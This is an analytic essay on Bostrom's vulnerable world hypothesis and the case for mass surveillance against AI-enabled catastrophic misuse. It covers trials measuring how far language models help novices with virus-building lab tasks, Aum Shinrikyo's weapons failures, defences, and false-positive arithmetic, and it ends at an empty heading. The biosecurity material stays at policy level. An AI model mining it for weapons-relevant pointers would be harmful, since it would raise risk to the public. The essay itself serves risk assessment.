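# Mass surveillance as a response to AI-enabled catastrophic misuse

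## The argument that preventing catastrophe requires watching everyone

Some philosophers and policy writers argue that if technology ever lets one person or a small group kill millions, governments could prevent disaster only by watching everyone. Criminal law works mostly through deterrence and punishment after the fact, which do little to stop an attacker who is willing to go to prison or die. AI systems that help users with biology or hacking might increase the number of people able to attempt catastrophic misuse, meaning people's deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or comparable damage. AI also lets a state analyse far more speech, text and video than human officers could.

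Mass surveillance means monitoring a whole population, or all users of a service, without prior suspicion of any of them. Targeted surveillance means monitoring particular people or accounts because of specific grounds for suspicion. Police who tap the phone of a man who has threatened to poison a reservoir are doing targeted surveillance. A company that scans every customer's messages for such threats is doing mass surveillance, even if its staff read only a few of them. Some measures fall in between, such as a laboratory's background checks on all its staff, which require no suspicion but cover only the people who work there. The argument for mass surveillance starts from the fact that targeted surveillance requires a lead, and someone who works alone, has no record and tells nobody may not provide one.

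### Where an attack could show itself

An attack with a weapon of mass destruction passes through roughly five stages, from the idea to the release. It could leave traces with the attacker, on their phone or computer, at an AI service they consult, in the computing hardware that runs large AI models, or with a supplier of ingredients and equipment.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Where it could show |
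|---|---|---|
| Idea | Forms the wish to kill on a large scale and looks for a method | The person, through what they say to others; an AI service, if they ask it |
| Planning | Studies the method, works out the steps, perhaps recruits help | The AI service; notes and messages on the device; the hardware, if the work needs heavy computation |
| Materials | Buys, borrows or steals ingredients and equipment | The supplier; the person's workplace |
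| Assembly | Makes and tests the weapon | The person and the room they work in; any device that controls the equipment |
| Release | Takes the weapon to its target and uses it | The person, in the last hours or minutes |

Early signs of an attack leave time to act but are hard to tell from ordinary behavior, since students, novelists and worried parents also ask how toxins work. Late signs are clearer but leave almost no time. Attackers can also avoid some monitoring points more easily than others. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can see and refuse requests, but an attacker who runs a downloaded model at home deals with no provider. Monitoring materials would do little to detect a cyberattack, which requires hardly any.

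If every dangerous method needed a rare ingredient, governments could watch only the few firms that sell it. Watching everyone becomes the natural proposal only when the ingredients are ordinary and anyone could be the attacker. The best-known argument for taking that possibility seriously comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 article in *Global Policy* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

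### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white balls, some grey ones and so far no black one. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people don't check a ball's colour before drawing it and can't put it back afterwards.

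Bostrom's main illustration starts from a real event. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large industrial efforts could produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If a government had banned physics, dismissed physicists would have guessed at the reason, and some would have guessed correctly. After the first cities were destroyed, states might have confiscated glass and batteries, executed people for possessing them, and enforced the rules with informants, raids and constant monitoring. Bostrom calls this the optimistic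 version. In the other version, society fights civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

From this he draws the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition." This is his term for the present world order, which he says has three features. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, meaning detecting and stopping illegal acts before someone carries them out. The world has limited capacity for global governance, so it cannot reliably solve coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely. Many act from self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual," would cause mass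 destruction even if doing so would badly harm them.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He notes that 15 per cent is more than double the combined death toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza as a share of population, and that the Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less. He sets the threshold below human extinction because he is asking when the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He thinks even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

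### Four ways to be vulnerable

Of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability, only Type-1 leads directly to mass surveillance. In this "easy nukes" case, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Type-2a covers technologies that give powerful actors a reason to cause devastation, for example because a nuclear power that strikes first would escape retaliation. Type-2b covers cases in which very many people each gain by doing slight damage that adds up to devastation. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one. Type-0 covers accidents, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter.

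Watching individuals does little to address most of these vulnerabilities. Governments can usually hold polluters to account afterwards, because emissions take time to accumulate and a few cheats do not matter. In a nuclear first strike, the state itself is the danger, and Bostrom grants that stronger social control may have made past wars between states worse. So the argument for surveillance depends on Type-1 vulnerabilities.

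Whether a technology counts as Type-1 depends on both how easily people can use it to cause destruction and how much destruction it causes. Bostrom imagines a semi-skilled team of five who need a year to build one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. Terrorist groups would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so the technology might not count as Type-1. If the same team could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years. He points out that both Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect, and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them.

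Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, which in a world of about 8.3 billion means more than 8,300 people. The threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population is about 1.25 billion deaths. If each successful attack killed a million people, it would take about 1,250 successes to reach the threshold, so about one in seven of those 8,300 people would have to succeed. If one attack could kill more than a billion, one or two successes would be enough, and it would hardly matter if 99 per cent of the residual lacked the skill or patience. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess for which Bostrom offers no data, but the conclusion barely depends on it if attacks are that destructive.

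### Why lesser measures do not suffice in general

Bostrom regards one alternative, giving up technological development altogether, as unrealistic because it would require inventive activity to nearly stop everywhere. He also thinks that achieving it would itself be a catastrophe. He does favour giving up particular lines of work, such as laser methods of enriching uranium, and speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. These steps gain time, but they do not help permanently if attack has a lasting advantage over defence.

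Bostrom finds changing what people want less promising. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the set of people willing to cause such destruction, would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He does not show the calculation, but it can be reconstructed by assuming that uncertainty about how many attackers a future black ball would need to devastate civilization is spread evenly over orders of magnitude. A technology needing one to ten attackers would then be about as likely as one needing ten to a hundred. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents catastrophe only if the number needed lies between half the old total and the old total. That range covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three orders of magnitude, the risk falls by about a tenth; if it spans six, by about a twentieth.

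Secrecy fails because other people rediscover what one group hides, and because any one of the many people who know a secret can publish it. Restricting materials works well for rare ones but not at all for common ones such as glass and batteries. Deterrence does not work against people who would go ahead even if they were certain to be caught. More caution among responsible scientists does almost nothing to stop irresponsible ones.

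That leaves the two capacities whose absence defined the semi-anarchic condition. For Type-1 vulnerabilities, the critical one is preventive policing, which has to be extremely reliable because there may be many attempts. If a hundred groups try and the police have an independent 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance that they stop them all is only about 37 per cent. To raise that to 99 per cent, they would need about a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each group.

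The weak point in this argument is the word "general". Each lesser measure fails against some imaginable technology, but it may still work against the one that actually arrives. Bostrom knows this, and for biology he recommends background checks in some laboratories, tighter customer checks by suppliers, and DNA synthesis as a service from a few closely monitored providers instead of machines anyone can buy. He calls these measures partial and possibly temporary. But a reader who expects the first real danger to be biological, and to depend for some years on equipment that few people own, can accept nearly everything in the paper and still conclude that monitoring suppliers comes first.

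### Why one state outside the system would be enough

Each state controls preventive policing only within its own borders. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions of people worldwide, an attacker would need only one country that does not monitor its residents. On the guess that one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, a state with 1 per cent of the world's population would contain about 80 such people, not counting anyone who moved there to prepare an attack. Bostrom therefore compares a state that declines to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, but considers it far more dangerous to its neighbours.

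This is why he pairs surveillance with global governance, since some body must be able to compel the hold-outs. He adds that, under the hypothesis, a superpower dominant enough to impose the scheme in an emergency could do this instead of a world government with a democratic mandate. The need for compulsion makes the argument much more demanding, because to be protected a country must give up its own privacy and also make sure that everyone else gives up theirs.

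### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates what very intensive monitoring could look like with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after the prison design in which a guard can observe every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings. When the software flags something suspicious, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most indoor rooms and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until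 an investigation needs them, and other systems and people monitor the officers.

The tag is aimed mainly at the later stages of an attack. It would record a man culturing bacteria in his garage or carrying his purchases home. It would also record any planning he spoke, wrote or typed. Bostrom observes that the authorities would not need to break encryption if they could read the screen over the user's shoulder. A plan that stayed in his head would go undetected until he started to act on it.

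Bostrom writes that if the price of monitoring one person for a year fell to around US$140, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8.3 billion people, the cost would be about US$1.16 trillion, just under 1 per cent of current world output of roughly US$120 trillion at market exchange rates. In 2019, with about 7.7 billion people and output near US$88 trillion, the share would have been about 1.2 per cent. Bostrom was therefore presumably measuring GDP in purchasing-power terms, which make the world economy much larger and bring the share comfortably below 1 per cent.

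The US$140 is the harder number to believe. It comes to 38 cents a day, which has to pay for the device, the transmission and storage of video around the clock, the machine analysis and the officers. The tags would also take a larger share of income in poor countries than the world average, reaching 14 per cent in a country that produces US$1,000 per head a year. Because of the one-state problem, poor countries could not opt out, so richer ones would have to pay for them. Bostrom expects savings from less crime and smaller budgets for police, courts and prisons, and thinks the system might pay for itself, but he gives no figures for this.

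He also mentions versions that stop short of universal coverage. Only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear the tag. A state might bar weak suspects from buying certain equipment or, far more harshly, lock up anyone judged, on unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might well support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. These options are closer to targeted surveillance, and their effectiveness depends on whether the list contains the right people. The paper does not address whether a state could draw up such a list, which is an empirical question.

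### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom argues that waiting to build a surveillance system until a specific danger appears could be too late. A system like the Panopticon would take many years to build and make reliable, and more years to win political support. The warning might last only days or hours, for example if a leading laboratory published a result and a blogger worked out how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. He also cites the Cold War as evidence that even an acknowledged threat does not reliably produce cooperation. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war might destroy them, yet several decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

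He suggests building the capacity in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this has its own risks, because a later government could switch on a dormant system (he calls this "turnkey totalitarianism"), and he mentions designs that would require several independent parties to consent before anyone saw anything. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a cruder one begun in panic, so the net effect on the risk of tyranny could go either way.

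The timing argument is the most important part of the paper, because without it the hypothesis would justify little more than staying alert. Taken alone, it would justify standing preparations at any date and at any level of evidence, since nobody can ever rule out that a black ball will appear next week. But its force depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true, and Bostrom says the strength of the reason to prepare is roughly proportional to that probability.

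That probability is hard to estimate. In the sympathetic but wary *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen points out that the hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, since it concerns all possible future technologies. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to turn up even if the world stays semi-anarchic, and he treats the two as ends of a continuum. He thinks most people hold the friendly view by default and have never argued for it. He doubts it because fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics were probably all impossible to foresee before people understood the science behind them.

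### What Bostrom claimed, and how readers took it

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but says the available evidence makes it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says it gives a pro tanto reason for mass surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and does not claim that the world should adopt mass surveillance all things considered. He mostly leaves the other reasons aside because he considers them familiar. He lists the main dangers, including that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, leave dissenters nowhere to hide from majorities, and make people guarded and conventional because everything is on the record. He also lists benefits such as less crime and more trust, but does not judge whether they outweigh the dangers.

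Many readers took the paper to make a stronger claim. Bostrom presented the idea at the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2019, and the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported, in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, that he had argued for mass surveillance and suggested fitting everyone with freedom tags. In the same article, Bostrom said that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". His point was that a general capacity to survive black balls would require it, and he conceded "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly complained that critics often misread Bostrom, who calls mass surveillance necessary only if a technology exists that would let a single malicious act kill billions.

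The conditional reading fits the text better, but parts of the article support the other one. It opens with a box of policy implications, where Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with such inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He writes that his analysis should make people more favourable to policies that strengthen these capacities, and he closes by advising anyone able to influence them to consider that fundamental change may be the only general protection. Nielsen describes the scheme as an extreme solution, best considered when the hypothesis is highly likely and a catastrophic technology is imminent. That is a fair account of when to switch such a system on, but on the timing argument it would by then be too late to start building one. So Bostrom does not want everyone under watch now, but he does give governments a reason to acquire the means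 now.

Other critics dispute the substance of the argument. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (Maxwell Tabarrok, 2022), the essay that drew the comment above, argues that a global surveillance state might fail to reduce existential risk and might even increase it, and that fast and broad technological progress can lower the chance of drawing a black ball. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (Catherine Brewer, 2022) concludes that ubiquitous worldwide surveillance is not a good idea as things stand, objecting that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that nobody has to take continued technological development for granted. The first of these objections is strongest where an attack needs many participants or many separate successes. It is weaker where one person could kill billions, because even a few people who wanted to would be too many.

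Bostrom has since distanced himself further from advocating mass surveillance. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, he counted a global surveillance dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow among the possible existential catastrophes, alongside extinction. In a later podcast conversation with Spencer Greenberg, reissued as The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, he said that people accuse him of promoting the freedom tag, and that he chose the name deliberately to bring out how Orwellian it was. He said his gut sympathies lie with individuals who defy the state bureaucracy, but that on reflection he does not know which arrangement would make the future go best and is closer to agnostic. He also said that if there is a black ball, he would expect it to come from something that intermediate levels of AI make possible, such as a tool for designing biological weapons.

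## Whether AI gives small groups the power the argument assumes

If Bostrom is right that a black ball would most likely come from something that intermediate AI makes possible, the case for watching everyone depends on how many people could now carry out a catastrophic attack, how many of them would want to, and how quickly AI is adding to their number. A short formula separates these factors and shows how much each one matters.

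### Putting numbers on a Type-1 vulnerability

How close the world is to a Type-1 vulnerability, Bostrom's "easy nukes" case, depends largely on three quantities. Let N be the number of people capable of attempting such an attack, m the share of them who want to, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is then

λ = N × m × s

Each capable person has a chance of m × s of carrying out a successful attack. If people act independently, the chance that nobody does is (1 − ms)^N, which for small values of ms is almost exactly e^(−λ). So the chance of at least one success is

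P = 1 − e^(−λ)

The table sets m at one in a million, the share that Bostrom finds plausible, and assumes that every attempt succeeds.

| Capable people (N) | Expected successes (λ) | Chance of at least one (P) | Share of attempts police must stop to bring P down to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1% | none |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 90% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 99% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | 99.9% |

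The last column matters most for surveillance. Stopping a given share of attempts lowers λ by that share, and shrinking N or s by the same share has the same effect. A control on materials that keeps the number of capable people at 10,000 instead of a million protects as well as a police force that catches 99 out of 100 plotters, and it doesn't require watching the general population.

The formula doesn't specify a time period, so P covers whatever period m covers. If m is the share of people who would try at some point in a decade, P is the risk per decade. The formula also treats attackers as independent, although attacks inspire imitators. Bostrom expects that after one such attack the option would be on everybody's mind, which would raise m. Finally, P is the chance of at least one success, so it equals the chance of devastation only if one success is enough to cause it.

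AI acts mainly on N and s, by explaining methods to people who did not know them and by correcting their mistakes. It may also increase the damage one successful attack can do. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on genomes to design complete genomes. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses that infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*. Viruses of this kind do not infect people, but a tool that can design a whole genome is relevant to how bad the worst attack could be, which trials of novices do not measure.

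### What happened when novices had AI help

The best evidence on beginners comes from an experiment in a physical laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading large language models (the systems behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus common in gene therapy. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right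 reagents from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Only four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. The LLM group did better at growing human cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, and did so about six days sooner. It also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis of all the tasks pooled together, which they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLM access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

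If the ratio of 1.4 carried over to s and λ was 0.01, the chance of a successful attack would rise from 1 per cent to 1.4 per cent, or to 2.6 per cent at the top of the interval. If λ was already 1, the ratio of 1.4 would raise the chance from 63 to 75 per cent. Help on the scale of mid-2025 models would therefore add much absolute risk only where the world is already close to a Type-1 vulnerability.

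The trial was too small to settle the question for the models it tested, and it does not settle it for later ones. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without LLMs and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had little practice using LLMs, and 40 per cent of the LLM group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. In other respects, participants had an easier job than an attacker would, because they were given a fully equipped laboratory and the work was split into separate tasks.

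A later reading of the same data suggests that bad advice caused many of the failures. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. They looked at how participants chose which DNA fragments to join and how to join them, a step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 LLM users who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21 per cent) made the right product, so poor laboratory technique looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong fragments in their last attempt and four more had used the wrong method. Of the 29 who had a workable plan, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded.

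Rodriguez and colleagues rightly present 41 per cent as an upper figure, because people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. But they also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly worded questions better. If those findings hold, a repeat of the trial with these models would probably show a larger effect. However, more than half of the people with a sound plan still failed, so better advice alone would not make novices succeed reliably.

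AI already has a large effect on tasks that people can do entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems, and those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with LLMs beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices could have gotten more out of the models than they did.

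The gap between performance on a computer and performance in a lab has led many people to rely on tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by doing and find hard to write down, as a barrier to misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also writing for SecureBio, think this is a mistake. They estimate that manual techniques such as pipetting take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while learning to diagnose failures that no manual covers takes years. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the quickly learned skills. In Hong's trial, over half of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive within eight weeks, which supports their view of the individual skills. But 9 of the 153 participants completed the whole sequence, which counts against their view that those skills are enough.

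Novices may be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, finds mixed evidence on whether AI helps people with laboratory tasks, but notes that experts in neighbouring fields could use it to bridge gaps in their knowledge. Hong and colleagues deliberately excluded people with that training. According to figures that Jia and colleagues cite, American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022. Ten years at that rate would give 1.3 million graduates. If AI made all of them capable of an attack and certain to succeed, and one in a million wanted to carry one out, the formula would give a 73 per cent chance of at least one attack. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the chance would be about 1.3 per cent. The risk from trained people therefore depends heavily on the success rate, s, and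 a trial of beginners provides little evidence about that.

Developers run their own tests before they release a model. Reflection, which develops the Beam model, asked novices to write a plan for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon, and compared the help they got from Beam with the help they got from Kimi K3, an existing model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a rubric of 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. The trial was small, covered one pathogen and involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. Reflection used it as one input in judging marginal risk, the danger that the release adds to what people can already get. Marginal risk is a sensible basis for deciding on one release but a poor guide to N, because each model in a long series could add little to the one before while the series as a whole adds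 a great deal.

### What Aum Shinrikyo had and what it lacked

Besides knowledge, an attacker needs a place to work, money, equipment, time, a way to spread the agent, and enough secrecy to finish. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had more of these than almost any private group before or since. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, assets in the hundreds of millions of dollars, its own compounds and several followers with postgraduate training in science.

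Its biological programme failed. From 1990 members tried to produce and release botulinum toxin, with no known casualties. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained of the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, and scientists later established that the bacteria were a harmless strain used to vaccinate animals. The sect had more success with sarin, a nerve agent, which it used to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994. On 20 March 1995 its members released impure sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. The sect had also built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but never got it to work as intended.

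In the formula, Aum belonged to the motivated share, and its s was close to zero for a biological attack and moderate for a chemical attack of limited size. AI help would probably have changed some of this. Aum's choice of a harmless strain was an error of knowledge, the kind a competent adviser would catch. Its trouble scaling up production and dispersal was partly a lack of knowledge and partly an engineering problem, and engineering advice helps only people who can act on it. Even with excellent advice, a lone attacker would have lacked Aum's buildings, budget and staff.

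The authorities also failed to stop Aum because they did not act in time on evidence they already had, rather than because they lacked monitoring. People who lived near its compound had complained of fumes, investigators had found chemical traces of sarin production in the soil nearby by late 1994, and the police were planning a large raid when the sect attacked the subway, partly to disrupt the raid. A group large enough to build a weapons plant leaves such evidence. The argument for mass surveillance assumes attackers who don't, so it depends on AI making a few people as capable as a well-funded organisation.

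### How many people want mass destruction

Nobody has measured m. The motives Bostrom has in mind include ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, mental illness and curiosity. Airline pilots offer a rough check on his estimate of one in a million, because each of them can kill a few hundred people at will. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight deliberately crashed it, killing all 150 people on board. Investigators have attributed a handful of other crashes to deliberate acts by pilots. Perhaps a million people have held the job over a few decades, so the rate is several in a million, even though airlines screen their pilots. But these pilots mostly seem to have wanted to die, and being willing to kill a planeload of strangers in the process is far from wanting to kill a billion people. For attacks of the size Bostrom has in mind, m could well be much lower.

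Brewer's essay divides malicious people by motive. Those who use violence to win something can negotiate or accept a compromise, so other measures can reach them. Those who want destruction for its own sake cannot, but they are far fewer, and she expects them to be less competent and less well connected. She adds that people who want terrible things to happen already exist, as do the means to cause them, yet catastrophes on this scale have not happened. Either they are harder to cause than they look, or the people who want them are inept, or existing precautions work better than critics admit. All three explanations lower λ, and Aum illustrates the first two. But this record comes from a period when s was low for everybody, so it is weak evidence of what the same people could do with a much better adviser.

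In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual as fixed. He argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies produce many of its members, so resisting totalitarianism and deradicalising its followers would shrink it. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death, but a fictional case is not evidence of how common this path is. Aum arose in a democracy, though it was totalitarian enough internally to fit his definition, which covers ideologies as well as regimes. He is more convincing when he warns that expanded surveillance and policing, even when well meant, could radicalise more people. In the formula, such a system would lower the share of attempts that get through but raise m.

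How much shrinking the residual helps depends on how many people are capable of causing a catastrophe. At a λ of 0.01, halving m halves the risk. At a λ of 10, it lowers P only from 99.995 per cent to 99.3 per cent. This reconciles Ćirković with Bostrom, who put the benefit at only 5 or 10 per cent but assumed that a Type-1 vulnerability had already arrived. Bostrom allows that a new black-ball technology might at first be usable only by specialists in one kind of laboratory, perhaps for several years, and that screening them could substantially reduce the risk.

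### Defence as an alternative

Societies can avoid devastation by limiting the harm attacks do, as well as by preventing them. The main defences against a pandemic are vaccines, protective equipment and the filtering of indoor air. The main defence against cyberattacks is patching, the repair of software flaws before attackers use them. Tabarrok builds his case against surveillance on such technologies. He argues that because some inventions neutralise others, faster invention shortens the time humanity is exposed to a danger without a defence. In the discussion that followed his essay, he compared the costs of attack and defence. If an engineered virus cost its maker $5 per infection, a vaccine at $1 a dose or masks at 50 cents might be enough to counter it.

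Bostrom also favours protective inventions, such as outbreak monitoring and air filtration. But he cautions that protection can come after the danger does, and that for some weapons it may never come. He doubts, for example, that any affordable defence against nuclear explosions is possible. A reader who replied to Tabarrok added that an attacker needs to use a weapon only once, in one place, whereas a defence has to work everywhere and all the time.

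Both gaps have appeared in practice. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first regulator approved a fully tested vaccine in December. Eleven months was extraordinarily fast, but millions of people died during the wait and afterwards, many of them in countries that received doses late. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, because many computer owners had not installed the patch. Filtering air seems to involve less delay, since it works against any airborne germ before anyone has identified it, but it protects only the buildings that have it.

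AI could narrow the time gap. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times, the lab has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Tabarrok's argument is strongest for defences that can be installed before an attack, and gives little reassurance where defenders can't know what they must stop until the attack has happened.

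Ćirković also proposes a way to get more warning. He wants researchers to map the space of possible technologies and mark the dangerous areas before anyone reaches them. He compares Bostrom to a driver who knows nothing about engines and concludes that someone must monitor every part of his car, when a good mechanic already knows which parts tend to fail. The proposal fits biology reasonably well, because many dangerous methods are extensions of known ones. But as Bostrom notes about risk assessment in general, a careful list of ways to cause disaster can itself help people cause one.

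### How near the threshold is

In biology, one success could be enough, because a pathogen spreads by itself. A λ of around 1 would therefore amount to a Type-1 vulnerability if the pathogen could kill more than a billion people. The evidence suggests that the world has not reached that point. In a 2025 trial, AI gave beginners modest help with lab work, and even Aum, which had money and scientists, failed to make an effective biological weapon. But the gap is shrinking where AI has the most effect. Models now outdo many experts at planning, the mistakes that held back novices in 2025 are disappearing, and better advice may help trained biologists most, whom the trial left out. For now, almost any attacker would also have to obtain equipment and materials from somebody, which supports the case for monitoring suppliers first.

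Cyberattacks differ on almost every factor. The attacker needs no laboratory and few materials, so skill is the main barrier, and AI lowers it directly. The share of people motivated to attack is also far larger than one in a million. Bostrom points out that hackers have shut down a city's services for ransom, and that more people will take part in attacks that do less harm. But each cyberattack does far less damage than his threshold requires. NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in 2017, cost an estimated US$10 billion worldwide. Losing half of world output for a decade, at today's US$120 trillion a year, would cost US$600 trillion, about 60,000 times as much. This comparison would be misleading if one attack could black out a continent's power grid for months, because the losses would then compound instead of adding up. Short of that, AI is likely to make cyberattacks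 more frequent well before it lets a small group devastate civilization with one, and patching, backups and ordinary policing can contain frequent, limited attacks.

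## Finding a few attackers in a large population

A government that monitored everyone for signs of a planned attack would still have to pick out the few people planning one. The monitoring system's detection rate is the share of plotters it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of innocent people it flags. Officers acting on the flags care most about the share that are correct, which depends on both rates and on how rare plotters are.

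### One country, 300 plotters

Imagine a country of 300 million people, 300 of whom are planning a catastrophic attack. That is one in a million, the share Bostrom finds plausible. The system catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. One pass through the population gives these results:

- Plotters flagged: 300 × 0.99 = 297
- Plotters missed: 3
- Innocent people flagged: 299,999,700 × 0.001 ≈ 300,000
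- Share of flags that are correct: 297 ÷ 300,297 ≈ 0.1 per cent

So about one flagged person in a thousand is a plotter. Someone who knows only that the system correctly clears 99.9 per cent of innocent people may assume that anyone it flags is almost certainly guilty, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) argues that the fallacy makes large numbers of false positives unavoidable even in extremely accurate mass surveillance, and that the EU's courts and legislators struggle to account for it.

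Bostrom's ratio of a hundred innocent people jailed for every real plotter would allow 29,700 innocent people to be jailed along with the 297 plotters caught in the example. Staying within that limit requires a false-positive rate of about 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the rate in the example. His 1 per cent threshold for preventive detention sets almost the same standard, because if a hundred innocent people are jailed for every plotter, each prisoner has about a 1 per cent chance of being guilty. A person flagged in the example has only a 0.1 per cent chance, so even this very harsh rule would not justify detaining someone because of a flag alone.

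Screening people repeatedly makes the target harder to meet. Suppose the system meets the 0.01 per cent rate at each daily check, and its errors on different days are independent. Over a year it would flag 3.6 per cent of innocent people at least once, or nearly 11 million. To keep the year's total at 30,000, it could wrongly flag only about one person in 3.65 million each day. Real errors are not independent, since a chemistry teacher who looks suspicious on Monday will probably look suspicious on Tuesday. Fewer people would therefore be flagged, but some of them would be flagged repeatedly. Daily screening also gives the system more chances to catch plotters, but only those who eventually reveal something.

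### Why three misses can be too many

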